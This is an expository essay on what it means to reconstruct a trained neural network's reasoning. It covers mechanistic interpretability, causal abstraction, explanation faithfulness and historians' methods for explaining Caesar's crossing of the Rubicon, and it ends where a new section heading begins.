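# Reconstructing the reasoning of a trained neural network: what would count, and whether it can be done

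## What is known about a trained network, and what is missing

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the numbers those calculations depend on. As a result, the engineers who built a network can read every number in it and still, in most cases, be unable to say how it reached a particular answer. Reconstructing a network's reasoning means explaining, in terms people can follow, how it got from its input to its output. Doctors, lenders and the companies that build the largest networks all have uses for such explanations, but they don't all need the same thing, which is partly why they haven't agreed on what an adequate explanation would be.

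### The arithmetic

A network consists of layers of units called neurons, after their loose resemblance to brain cells. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. After training, the weights stay the same, but the numbers the neurons compute, called activations, change with each input.

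According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, an algorithm improves a network's performance during training by adjusting its weights when it makes mistakes. In an image network, the early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and the deeper layers faces or objects, though no programmer specified these features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how such models learn "but not what they learn".

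A language model is a network that has learned from text. It receives a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most leading models are transformers, a design in which every token has its own list of numbers and each layer adds something to that list. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the list after layer L is

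h_L = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L)

Here h_0 encodes the token itself, A_k is the contribution of the "attention" part of layer k, and M_k is the contribution of that layer's block of ordinary neurons. Attention carries information from one token's list to another's. The ordinary neurons rework what is already in a list, and Barez and colleagues report that these neurons often supply stored facts.

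Anyone who has the weights can see all of this. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it results in the behaviour they see. They can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare their position to that of a physicist who knows every particle perfectly and can move each atom at will, but who would still need a theory of the weather.

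As an explanation, the network's arithmetic is complete and true, but a person who has the full list of multiplications for one input must run the whole calculation again to learn what happens on the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. They argue that a good explanation uses the regularities in what a system does, so that a person can reproduce the observations from something much shorter, or predict new ones. They add that shortness isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

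### Features, circuits and interventions

Labeling each neuron with what it responds to mostly fails to give a shorter account of the network, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has to represent more things than it has neurons, and therefore stores them as overlapping patterns spread across many neurons.

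If so, the patterns are a better unit than the neurons. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as "this text is in French". Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from one layer of 512 neurons, including features for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences. Barez and colleagues require both that the pattern appear whenever French does and that changing it also change the network's behaviour related to French. They also warn that a network may use concepts people have no words for, and that researchers have mostly looked for concepts that are easy to name.

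A circuit is a part of a network, such as a few features and the connections between them, to which researchers attribute one identifiable piece of the network's computation. This attribution may be premature. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis can find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. They also point out that most current methods trace how the network produces a single token, whereas the behaviour of interest often unfolds over a long answer.

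Claims of this sort need a test, usually an intervention in which researchers change an internal value and observe the effect on the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take as their standard a case in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the answer became "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had merely accompanied the computation, the swap should have made no difference. Šekrst and Geld value this procedure because the check does not rely on the explanation it is checking.

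Language models also produce text that looks like a reconstruction of their reasoning. This text, called a chain of thought, is the working that a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that wrote no working answered "sugar cube", while a model that wrote out its working considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the beans. Each token of that working is itself an output with its own arithmetic behind it, and how well the text matches that arithmetic has to be investigated.

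### Two senses of "reasoning"

So far, "reasoning" has meant both the process that produced an answer and the considerations that count in favour of it. A teacher who asks for the reasoning behind a pupil's solution may mean the second, and would then accept a proof that the pupil only thought of afterwards. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which is about giving reasons in law, draws a similar distinction between explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and justification, which also shows why the decision was right.

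Loan refusals show the difference between knowing a model's output and knowing the reasons for it. A lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must send her the "principal reasons", and "The algorithm outputted a no" is not enough. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) likens that answer to a parent's "because I said so". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read both the text and the purpose of the rules as requiring reasons that reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

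Suppose a lender screens applicants with a network small enough to follow by hand, a single neuron with two inputs. The first input is the applicant's debt as a share of her yearly income, and it has a weight of 1. The second is the share of the form she typed in capital letters, and training gave it a weight of 3 because of some accident in the lender's old records. One applicant's debt is 0.6 of her income, and she left caps lock on, so her second input is 1.0. Her total is 3.6, and the lender refuses everyone above 2.5. He writes to her that her debts are too high for her income, although debt contributed only 0.6 to the total.

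As a statement of considerations the letter is perfectly good, since debts of that size do count against lending. As an account of the process it is wrong. With no debt at all she would have scored 3.0, and the lender would still have refused her. With the caps lock off she would have scored 0.6 and had her loan. A letter that blamed the capital letters would be right about the process, and it would offer no respectable ground for refusing anybody. (If typing in capitals really did go with unpaid loans in the old records, someone may say, then it is evidence after all. Perhaps, but the lender would then have to defend that correlation as a ground for refusal, and his letter does not mention it.)

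Her debt did enter the sum, but the letter wrongly suggests that it decided the outcome. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), the rules require the lender to give the factors "actually considered or scored", but not to describe exactly how those factors affected the application. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds that the statutes and the regulation don't clearly define what counts as a principal reason.

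### Plausible and faithful accounts

The lender's letter is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people, but it is not faithful, because it does not match the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took this distinction from earlier work and sharpened it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They complained that their colleagues often confused the two properties, which they thought was dangerous. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may rely on grounds that played no part in the prediction.

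People can't tell that an account of a model's reasoning is unfaithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An account's usefulness is also poor evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, since the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, yet every highlight would be false as a claim about the model.

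Language models make the problem more pressing because they are good at sounding reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train these models makes their explanations of their own answers plausible by default, but does not ensure that the explanations are faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's internal ones. Only explanatory faithfulness requires a match with the model's process, and even that match will be imperfect. Any account that people can follow leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it will differ from the model on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful account a "unicorn" and recommend asking how faithful an account is, for which model and over which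 inputs. This seems right, but it assumes a way to measure degrees of faithfulness, and the existing measures conflict.

Suppose a second lender's network refuses any applicant who has high debts or a new job. An applicant has both, and an explanation of the refusal names only the debts. The network still refuses if we keep the debts and delete everything else, so the explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency. It also refuses if we delete only the debts, so the explanation fails completely on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an explanation to accurately represent the model's behaviour doesn't settle which comparisons matter, and that whoever picks a measure has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose and setting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language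 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, still treats how to assess faithfulness as an open problem.

### Reconstructible, reconstructed, understood

The claim that people "can" understand a network is also ambiguous. A network's reasoning is reconstructible if someone could give an adequate account of it, reconstructed once a researcher or an automated tool has produced such an account, and understood when some person grasps that account. Understanding requires an account, and the existence of an account proves that one was possible. But reasoning can be reconstructible without having been reconstructed, and reconstructed without anyone understanding it.

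The caps-lock network meets all three conditions, at least for anyone who has followed the calculations. A real lender's network, with many more weights, may be reconstructible even though nobody has tried. Or a consultant who has since died may have written a correct nine-hundred-page account of it that nobody else has read. The network's reasoning has then been reconstructed, but nobody understands it, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding a phenomenon means grasping an accurate explanation of it.

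Keeping the conditions apart removes some apparent disagreements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they succeed on new cases, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Without it, they argue, mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal mechanisms of networks) would be hopeless. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people know about how they do it, and fear that it will widen as models grow. Both may well be correct, because the gap concerns the accounts that people now have and grasp, while the conjecture concerns those they could have. Present failures therefore do not refute the conjecture, and its truth would not give anyone an understanding of a network now in use.

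All three definitions depend heavily on the word "adequate", and there are four main views of what it requires. On the algorithmic view, an adequate reconstruction states the algorithm that the network runs. One way to check such a reconstruction is causal abstraction, a tested correspondence between the network and a simpler algorithm. On the reasons view, an adequate reconstruction states the network's motivating reasons, if a network can have any. These are the considerations in light of which it arrived at its output. Those who put prediction and control first accept any account that lets people predict and change what the network does. Sceptics hold that some networks may have no reasoning that people can follow, in which case no adequate reconstruction of it exists.

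## The view that a reconstruction is the algorithm the network runs

Many people who study the insides of neural networks hold the algorithmic view, at least as a working assumption. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, describes a trained network as a set of weights that implement "neural algorithms". These algorithms transform an input into an output through a series of steps, and different parts of the network learn different steps. On this view, reconstructing the network's reasoning means stating the steps and identifying the part of the network that carries out each one.

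One can't work out the steps from the task alone, because networks often solve a problem differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide rather than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. "It recognises fish" may be true of such a model on most photographs, but it would wrongly lead us to expect the model to recognise a fish in the sea.

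They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network or designing a better one. This excludes somebody who predicts the network's outputs from long familiarity alone, and somebody who has memorised the mechanisms but can do nothing with them. Because it includes practical goals, the definition is rather close to the view that prediction and control are enough. It counts as an algorithmic view only because the ability has to rest on knowledge of the mechanisms.

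### Marr's three levels

"Algorithm" has a fairly definite sense here, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1982 he distinguished three levels for describing anything that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to networks. The computational level covers what the computation is for and why it suits that purpose. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the steps it takes from one to the other. The implementation level covers how something physical carries out those steps.

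Suppose a clerk has to find a name in an alphabetical register. She could read from the first page until she finds it. Or she could open the register in the middle, see which half the name must be in, and repeat the process on that half. These are two algorithms for the same computation. A computer could also follow either one, so neither depends on a particular implementation. An observer who sees only the page numbers she reports cannot tell which algorithm she uses.

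A network's implementation is the arithmetic and the chips that perform it. The algorithmic view concerns the steps that this arithmetic carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the account to be "runnable", meaning one could imagine turning it into a working program. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also put mechanistic interpretability in the middle. They liken it to biology, between the mathematics of training, which they liken to physics, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals, which they liken to psychology.

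### Mechanisms in organisms and in networks

An algorithm has no location, but a network that runs one must carry out its steps somewhere. To account for this, holders of the view borrow the idea of a mechanism from the philosophy of biology. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2024) describes a mechanism as parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. Explaining how the heart moves blood, for example, means describing its chambers and valves, what each of them does, and in what order. Scientists look for mechanisms by breaking a capacity down into simpler tasks (decomposition) and finding the part that performs each task (localisation). Sometimes they also build a model from what they find (recomposition).

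Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate a sufficiently complex network as they would an organism. Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and his colleagues found neurons in it that seemed to detect curves, and traced their connections back towards the input. Roughly, early neurons respond to edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and simple curves, and the curve detectors combine those. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters (the numbers that training sets). To test whether the neurons responded only to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves in general, the team tried artificial images, and found that the response did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in.

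One of the researchers then used what the team had learned to set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This is a demanding test, because a description that was vague at an important step would have been little help in choosing the weights. But the test compares the circuits' responses, and similar responses don't prove that the two circuits go through similar steps.

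Kästner and Crook think the effort is worthwhile mainly because of safety. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and pointing to the label would not explain why the network relied on it. After researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, they could explain the mistake and predict others like it.

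Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that some networks are too large. GPT-3, an older language model, has 175 billion parameters. They reply that nobody has to examine these one by one, because the same patterns recur within a network. How much this helps depends on how much repetition a given network contains, which researchers can learn only by examining it. Another objection is that biologists do not understand the brain either. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain, though that access has not been enough so far.

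### What an explanation has to match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this programme into a definition, counting an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, which picks the tokens and may give the network access to tools. An ontic explanation mentions only things that exist in the network, not fictions that help with prediction. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from input to output step by step, without gaps. "The network refused her because lenders want to avoid bad debts" would not qualify, because it gives a purpose but no steps. An explanation is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong.

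They acknowledge that considering only the model has a drawback. People deal with whole systems, and if a system runs its model many times or combines several models, an account of one model may leave much of the system's behaviour unexplained.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. To be right, it also needs explanatory faithfulness, which means that its steps match the model's. Let x_i be the activations of a model M at layer i, and let s_i be the activations at that layer according to an explanation E. E is explanatorily faithful to M to the extent that s_i matches x_i at every layer, for inputs drawn from some distribution D.

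This definition is hard to apply as it stands. An algorithm's intermediate values are things like "true" or "Texas", while a network's are long lists of numbers, and the definition does not say how to compare them. It also refers to layers, which need not match the steps of an intelligible account. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computation of many layers can be flattened into fewer or spread out again. A value can also match without affecting the network's output. Suppose the lender with the caps-lock network adds a neuron that computes the applicant's debt in dollars and has no connection to the output. An explanation with "find the debt in dollars" as one of its steps would still match that neuron's activation perfectly.

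Ayonrinde and Jaburi can deal with the idle neuron using an account of representation they take from Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the network uses that information. Misrepresentation must also be possible, meaning that copying in the pattern from another input can make the network treat the present input as having a property it lacks. The idle neuron carries information about the debt, but the network doesn't use that information, and changing the neuron could not make the network misrepresent anything.

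### Causal abstraction

Copying activations from one input to another is also the basic experiment in causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when an algorithm that people can follow is a faithful interpretation of a network whose details they know but cannot follow. To rule out "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the network's inner workings, they treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. The variables are activations in the network and quantities such as "the state that contains the city" in the algorithm.

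To compare the two, one needs a map from the network to the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call this map an alignment. It assigns to each variable X of the algorithm a set of neurons, and a function τ_X that translates their activations into a value of X. The translation of the inputs and outputs is clear from the way people use the network, but researchers have to discover the translation of the intermediate variables and check it by experiment. Under a given alignment, the algorithm H is a causal abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention that sets some activations I to the values i,

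τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

One can intervene on the network, let it run, and then translate the result, or translate the input and the intervention first and then run the algorithm on them. Both procedures must always give the same result.

In practice, researchers use interchange interventions, which only set activations to values that the network itself produces on some input. They run the network on a source input and record the activations that they have aligned with one of the algorithm's variables. Then they run it on a base input and, during the run, replace those activations with the recorded ones. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each agreement as a piece of evidence for the algorithm. The proportion of agreements is the interchange intervention accuracy:

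accuracy = (interchange interventions with the same output in network and algorithm) / (interchange interventions tried)

Researchers still use this score. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness and groups it with causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace activations with those from other inputs in ways that should leave the behaviour unchanged if their hypothesis is right. The experiment that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" resembled an interchange intervention, with "find the state, then find its capital" as the algorithm.

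*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that if every intervention has the predicted effect, researchers learn both what information the activations encode and what role they play in the network's behaviour. Copying the idle neuron's value from another applicant never changes the decision, so this experiment shows that the neuron is idle, which comparing activations does not.

### Two ways of computing XOR

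XOR, or "exclusive or", is a function of two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to compute it is

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

which checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Call this the OR-first algorithm. Another way is

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

which checks for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. Call this the two-case algorithm. Both give the right output for all four inputs, so no ordinary test of behaviour can separate them.

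The two algorithms give the same output for every input, but they give different outputs when the first intermediate value in a run on (0,0), the base, is replaced with its value from a run on (1,1), the source. In the OR-first algorithm, this value is a OR b, which is 0 for the base and 1 for the source. The other intermediate value, a AND b, stays at 0 after the swap, so the output is 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. In the two-case algorithm, the first intermediate value is a AND NOT b, which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output is still 0.

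A network with two intermediate neurons illustrates the experiment. Neuron 1 adds the inputs. Neuron 2 adds them, subtracts 1, and turns a negative result into zero. The output is neuron 1's value minus twice neuron 2's, and anything above one half counts as 1.

| Input (a, b) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
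| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the value 2 in the run on (1,1). If we copy that value into the run on (0,0), neuron 2 stays at 0, so the output is 2, which counts as 1. The OR-first algorithm predicts this result, but the two-case algorithm does not.

In this alignment, neuron 1 stands for a OR b, neuron 2 stands for a AND b, and any value above zero translates as 1. This loses some information, because neuron 1 distinguishes one input of 1 from two, while a OR b is 1 in both cases. The network agrees with the OR-first algorithm on all sixteen choices of base and source, whether we swap neuron 1 or neuron 2. If we instead take neuron 1 to stand for a AND NOT b, the two-case algorithm agrees with the network on ten of the sixteen, or 62.5 per cent.

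No other alignment with these neurons could make the two-case algorithm pass. Both neurons have the same values for (0,1) as for (1,0), whereas a AND NOT b is 0 for one of these inputs and 1 for the other, so it cannot be recovered from the neurons. An account on which the network counts the 1s and checks for exactly one would pass, though people disagree about whether evidence can single out one such rival. The two-case algorithm scored 62.5 per cent even though these neurons do not carry it out, so a middling accuracy on a real network means little until one knows how well a wrong account would have scored.

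### Failing and passing the test

Published work also includes networks that give correct outputs on every input but fail the test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four pairs of truth values but scores 81.25 per cent on the test, because it differs from the algorithm on six of 32 interchange interventions.

A low score may result from a poor alignment rather than a wrong algorithm. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues give a network that computes a AND b correctly. Its two intermediate neurons have the values 0.94a − 0.34b and 0.34a + 0.94b, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. An alignment that matches the first neuron to a and the second to b fails when the first neuron's value from the run on (1,1), which is 0.60, is put into the run on (0,1), where the second neuron is at 0.94.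 The sum is 1.54, so the output is "false", although both inputs should now count as true. The two activations are the original inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If one rotates them back before each swap and restores the rotation afterwards, the same algorithm passes every test.

A failed test therefore counts against the combination of an algorithm and an alignment. Trying every alignment is often impractical, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which automatically adjusts the rotation in small steps to improve the agreement. They tested it on a network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and must compute whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. The search found an alignment under which the obvious algorithm, which computes each equality and then compares the results, scored 100 per cent.

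Another experiment used a language model that judges whether one sentence entails another, where the two sentences differ by a single word. An algorithm with one intermediate variable, for whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal"), also scored 100 per cent. Closer analysis showed that the activations represented the two words separately rather than the relation between them. The algorithm was right about the effects of the swaps, but it would have been easy to conclude wrongly that the network stored the relation. This qualifies the claim that a verified alignment reveals what the activations encode.

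### Completeness, minimality and length

Researchers who describe a circuit, rather than a whole algorithm, usually require the circuit to reproduce the behaviour they are studying with the rest of the network switched off. They also want it to include everything in the network that contributes to the behaviour (completeness) and nothing else (minimality).

Completeness and minimality are hard to test. In the earlier example, a lender's network refuses anyone with high debts or a new job, and one applicant has both. The part of the network that checks debts is enough to produce her refusal, so a researcher who finds it may stop there, with an incomplete circuit. If he includes both parts and tests whether each is needed by removing it while keeping the other, the outcome doesn't change, and he may conclude that both are superfluous. But with both removed, the network would lend to everybody.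 To test minimality properly, he has to remove parts in combination, and each extra part doubles the number of combinations.

A third criterion is that the description should be short. Gauderis and colleagues make this precise with the principle of minimum description length, which measures everything by the number of bits needed to write it down:

L(model) = L(explanation) + L(model | explanation)

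The last term is the length of the corrections a reader would need to recover the model's behaviour from the explanation. For the caps-lock network, the explanation "it refuses forms typed almost entirely in capitals" is short but needs corrections, including one for an applicant who types no capitals and owes three times her income. Since researchers have the exact network, Gauderis and colleagues fix how much error is tolerable and look for the simplest explanation within that limit, rather than simply trading the two terms off.

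Their full proposal is that interpretations should be compositional, faithful and concise. An interpretation is compositional if it consists of parts that one can describe individually and that together make up the whole. One can satisfy this trivially by labelling every part "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that a reader be able to rebuild each part from its description. If f is what a part really does and f* is what the reader would rebuild, then

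d(f, f*) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of difference and ε is the tolerance. They argue that whoever can rebuild every part can recover the behaviour of the whole. This is certainly so when ε is zero. With a larger tolerance, small errors in early parts may grow as later parts work on them, and one would have to check the whole as well.

The demand for conciseness raises a different problem, because how simple an explanation is depends on who reads it. Gauderis and colleagues admit this, and instead measure the complexity of the network's own structure. A computer can optimise this measure without asking anyone, but researchers have to test with people whether the results are easier to follow.

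### Precision and the choice of inputs

One objection is that no account of a network is simply true, because each holds only at a chosen precision and for chosen inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry's Koan, which says that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

The XOR network illustrates this. In the experiment with base (0,0) and source (1,1), its output was 2, a value it never reaches in a normal run. The OR-first algorithm fails if we compare exact outputs, and passes only because we agreed to check whether the output was above one half. The choice of inputs matters just as much. When both inputs are one half, the network outputs 1, but the OR-first algorithm is defined only for 0s and 1s, so it doesn't apply. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*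 (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so researchers must also choose their experiments. A researcher who tried only the ten pairs on which the two-case algorithm agrees with the network would have given that algorithm a perfect score.

The objection is correct, but whether an account holds is still a question of fact once we have fixed the precision, the inputs and the experiments. A railway timetable is accurate to the minute, and a train leaving ten seconds late doesn't make it false. The two-case algorithm, however, does fail on all sixteen pairs taken together. Two accounts at different precisions can also both be true of the same language model, such as "it compares the two words" and "it stores the two words and then compares them".

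How precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that guaranteeing the behaviour of a critical system calls for a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may do for monitoring or steering. Deciding which inputs the explanation must cover is harder. Sharkey and colleagues want understanding that supports prediction even on arbitrary inputs, whereas explanatory faithfulness holds over a particular distribution. An account tested on ordinary photographs may be perfectly faithful for those and still be no help in predicting how the network responds to an apple with a label on it.

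Researchers have not adopted any of these criteria as the definition of success. Simon and colleagues report that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", though they mention causal abstraction as a recent proposal, and they list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem. They say many researchers instead assume informally that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms which people can, to some degree, understand. The last assumption combines the algorithmic view with the conjecture that people can understand learned algorithms. Interchange interventions can refute a particular algorithm under a particular alignment, but this assumption is harder to refute, because after any number of failures a researcher may still suppose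 that she has not thought of the right algorithm.

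## How historians and social scientists reconstruct an agent's reasoning

An interchange intervention requires changing the inside of the system being studied. Historians and sociologists can't do this to people, so they have to reconstruct a person's reasoning from what he did and wrote. They have argued for more than a century about when such a reconstruction succeeds, and the reasons view of neural networks takes its standard for success from this argument.

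This section uses the question of why Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon as its example throughout. In January 49 BC Caesar, the governor of Gaul, led a legion across this small river, which separated his province from Italy. A governor could not legally bring troops over that border, so crossing it meant civil war. The Senate had ordered Caesar to give up his army. Without a command he would lose his immunity from prosecution, and his enemies had talked of putting him on trial. In his own history of the war, Caesar writes that he was defending his standing and the rights of the tribunes, officials who had fled to him from Rome.

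### Weber's two requirements

In *Definition of Sociology*, Weber defines sociology as the interpretive understanding of social action in order to explain it causally. The text comes from *Economy and Society*, published in 1921, after his death. This kind of understanding, called *Verstehen* in German, means grasping the meaning an action had for the person who did it, whether or not that person was right.

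Weber distinguished direct understanding, in which an observer sees what someone is doing, such as chopping wood, from explanatory understanding, in which she also grasps the motive. The woodcutter may be working for a wage, stocking up on fuel or working off a fit of rage. An onlooker at the Rubicon could have understood directly that a general was taking soldiers into Italy. The dispute among historians is about his motive, which is a matter of explanatory understanding.

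Weber thought that an interpretation, however clear, remains only "a peculiarly plausible hypothesis" about the cause. A person's conscious motives may hide his real ones from him, so even an honest self-report has limited value. Two actions that look alike may have opposite motives. When motives conflict, an observer often cannot tell how strong each one was until she sees which prevailed.

An interpretation must be adequate in two ways. It is adequate on the level of meaning if its parts fit together in a way we recognise as typical, given our habits of thought and feeling. It is causally adequate if experience shows that events of this sort will probably follow one another in the same way. In Weber's example of an arithmetic problem, the correct solution is adequate on the level of meaning, while a causally adequate account gives the probability that people will reach it or make one of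 the usual mistakes.

The letter that blamed an applicant's debts, when her use of capital letters had decided the application, met only the first requirement. The opposite failure is a regularity that nobody can make sense of, which Weber calls an "incomprehensible statistical probability". Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) report something close to it in *The Thick Machine*. They trained a network to predict which emoji a Facebook user had chosen in reaction to a post, given the comment she wrote. It was right 51 per cent of the time, as often as the human players who competed against it. But correctly predicting a laughing face does not show whether the user was amused or sarcastic.

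For Caesar, the first requirement is easy to meet, because most of us can see why a proud man facing ruin would fight. To meet the second, Weber would have historians compare cases that are alike except for the supposed motive. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC after politicians transferred his command to a rival. Pompey faced no such threat when he came home in 62 BC, and he dismissed his army. Both cases support the view that the threat mattered, but there are only two of them, and they differ from Caesar's in many other ways. Where there are no suitable comparisons, historians have to imagine that Caesar faced no threat and work out what he would have done. Weber calls this "imaginary experiment" dangerous and uncertain.

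He also recommends first working out what a purely rational agent would have done, then explaining any departures by emotion or error. Caesar crossed in midwinter with one legion while most of his army was beyond the Alps, which looks rash but was sensible if he was counting on surprise. The historian can't tell which it was until she decides what Caesar believed, so the rational standard depends on part of the reconstruction it is supposed to help with.

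Weber opposed a German tradition that treated every historical sequence as unique. *Weber's Methodology of Social Science*, Talcott Parsons's introduction to the English translation, credits Weber with insisting that causal proof needs general concepts in history as much as in physics. The next two authors thought that one could explain an action without such generalisations.

### Collingwood and Dray

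In *The Idea of History* (1946), R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher who was also an archaeologist of Roman Britain, used Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon to distinguish the outside of an event from its inside. The outside is that certain men crossed a river on a certain date. The inside can be described only in terms of thought, and here it is Caesar's defiance of the law of the Republic. In his view, historians get at the inside by re-enactment, which means thinking Caesar's thought again in their own minds and judging it as they do so. A student who follows one of Euclid's proofs thinks what Euclid thought without feeling what he felt. Historians likewise rethink Caesar's thought, relying on evidence rather than direct access to his mind.

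Collingwood would accept that a historian had reconstructed Caesar's reasoning if she had worked out from the sources what problem Caesar faced, and had thought it through as he did to the decision to cross the Rubicon. In Collingwood's view, once she knows what happened, including what Caesar was thinking, she already knows why it happened.

The difficulty is in showing that the historian has reasoned as Caesar did. One historian may reason from the fear of a trial to crossing the Rubicon, and another from the wish to rule Rome. Like the two algorithms for XOR, the two trains of thought have the same output, so a historian who has gone through one of them has not shown that Caesar did. Weber thought it a great help to put oneself in the agent's place, but not essential, since "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". He did, however, insist on the causal check.

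William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), put the idea in a form that depends less on what goes on in the historian's mind. To explain an action rationally is to show that it was the thing to do, given what the agent believed and wanted:

1. Caesar believed that he would lose his army and face trial if he obeyed, and he wanted to keep his position.
2. For someone with those beliefs and aims, crossing was the thing to do.

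The beliefs don't have to be true. Some modern historians doubt that Caesar's enemies could have convicted him, but Dray's account requires only that Caesar thought they could. Caesar also didn't have to recite the argument to himself on the bank. Dray would accept the reconstruction once the historian had evidence for the beliefs and aims in the first line and could see that they made the crossing appropriate.

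### The objections of Hempel and Abel

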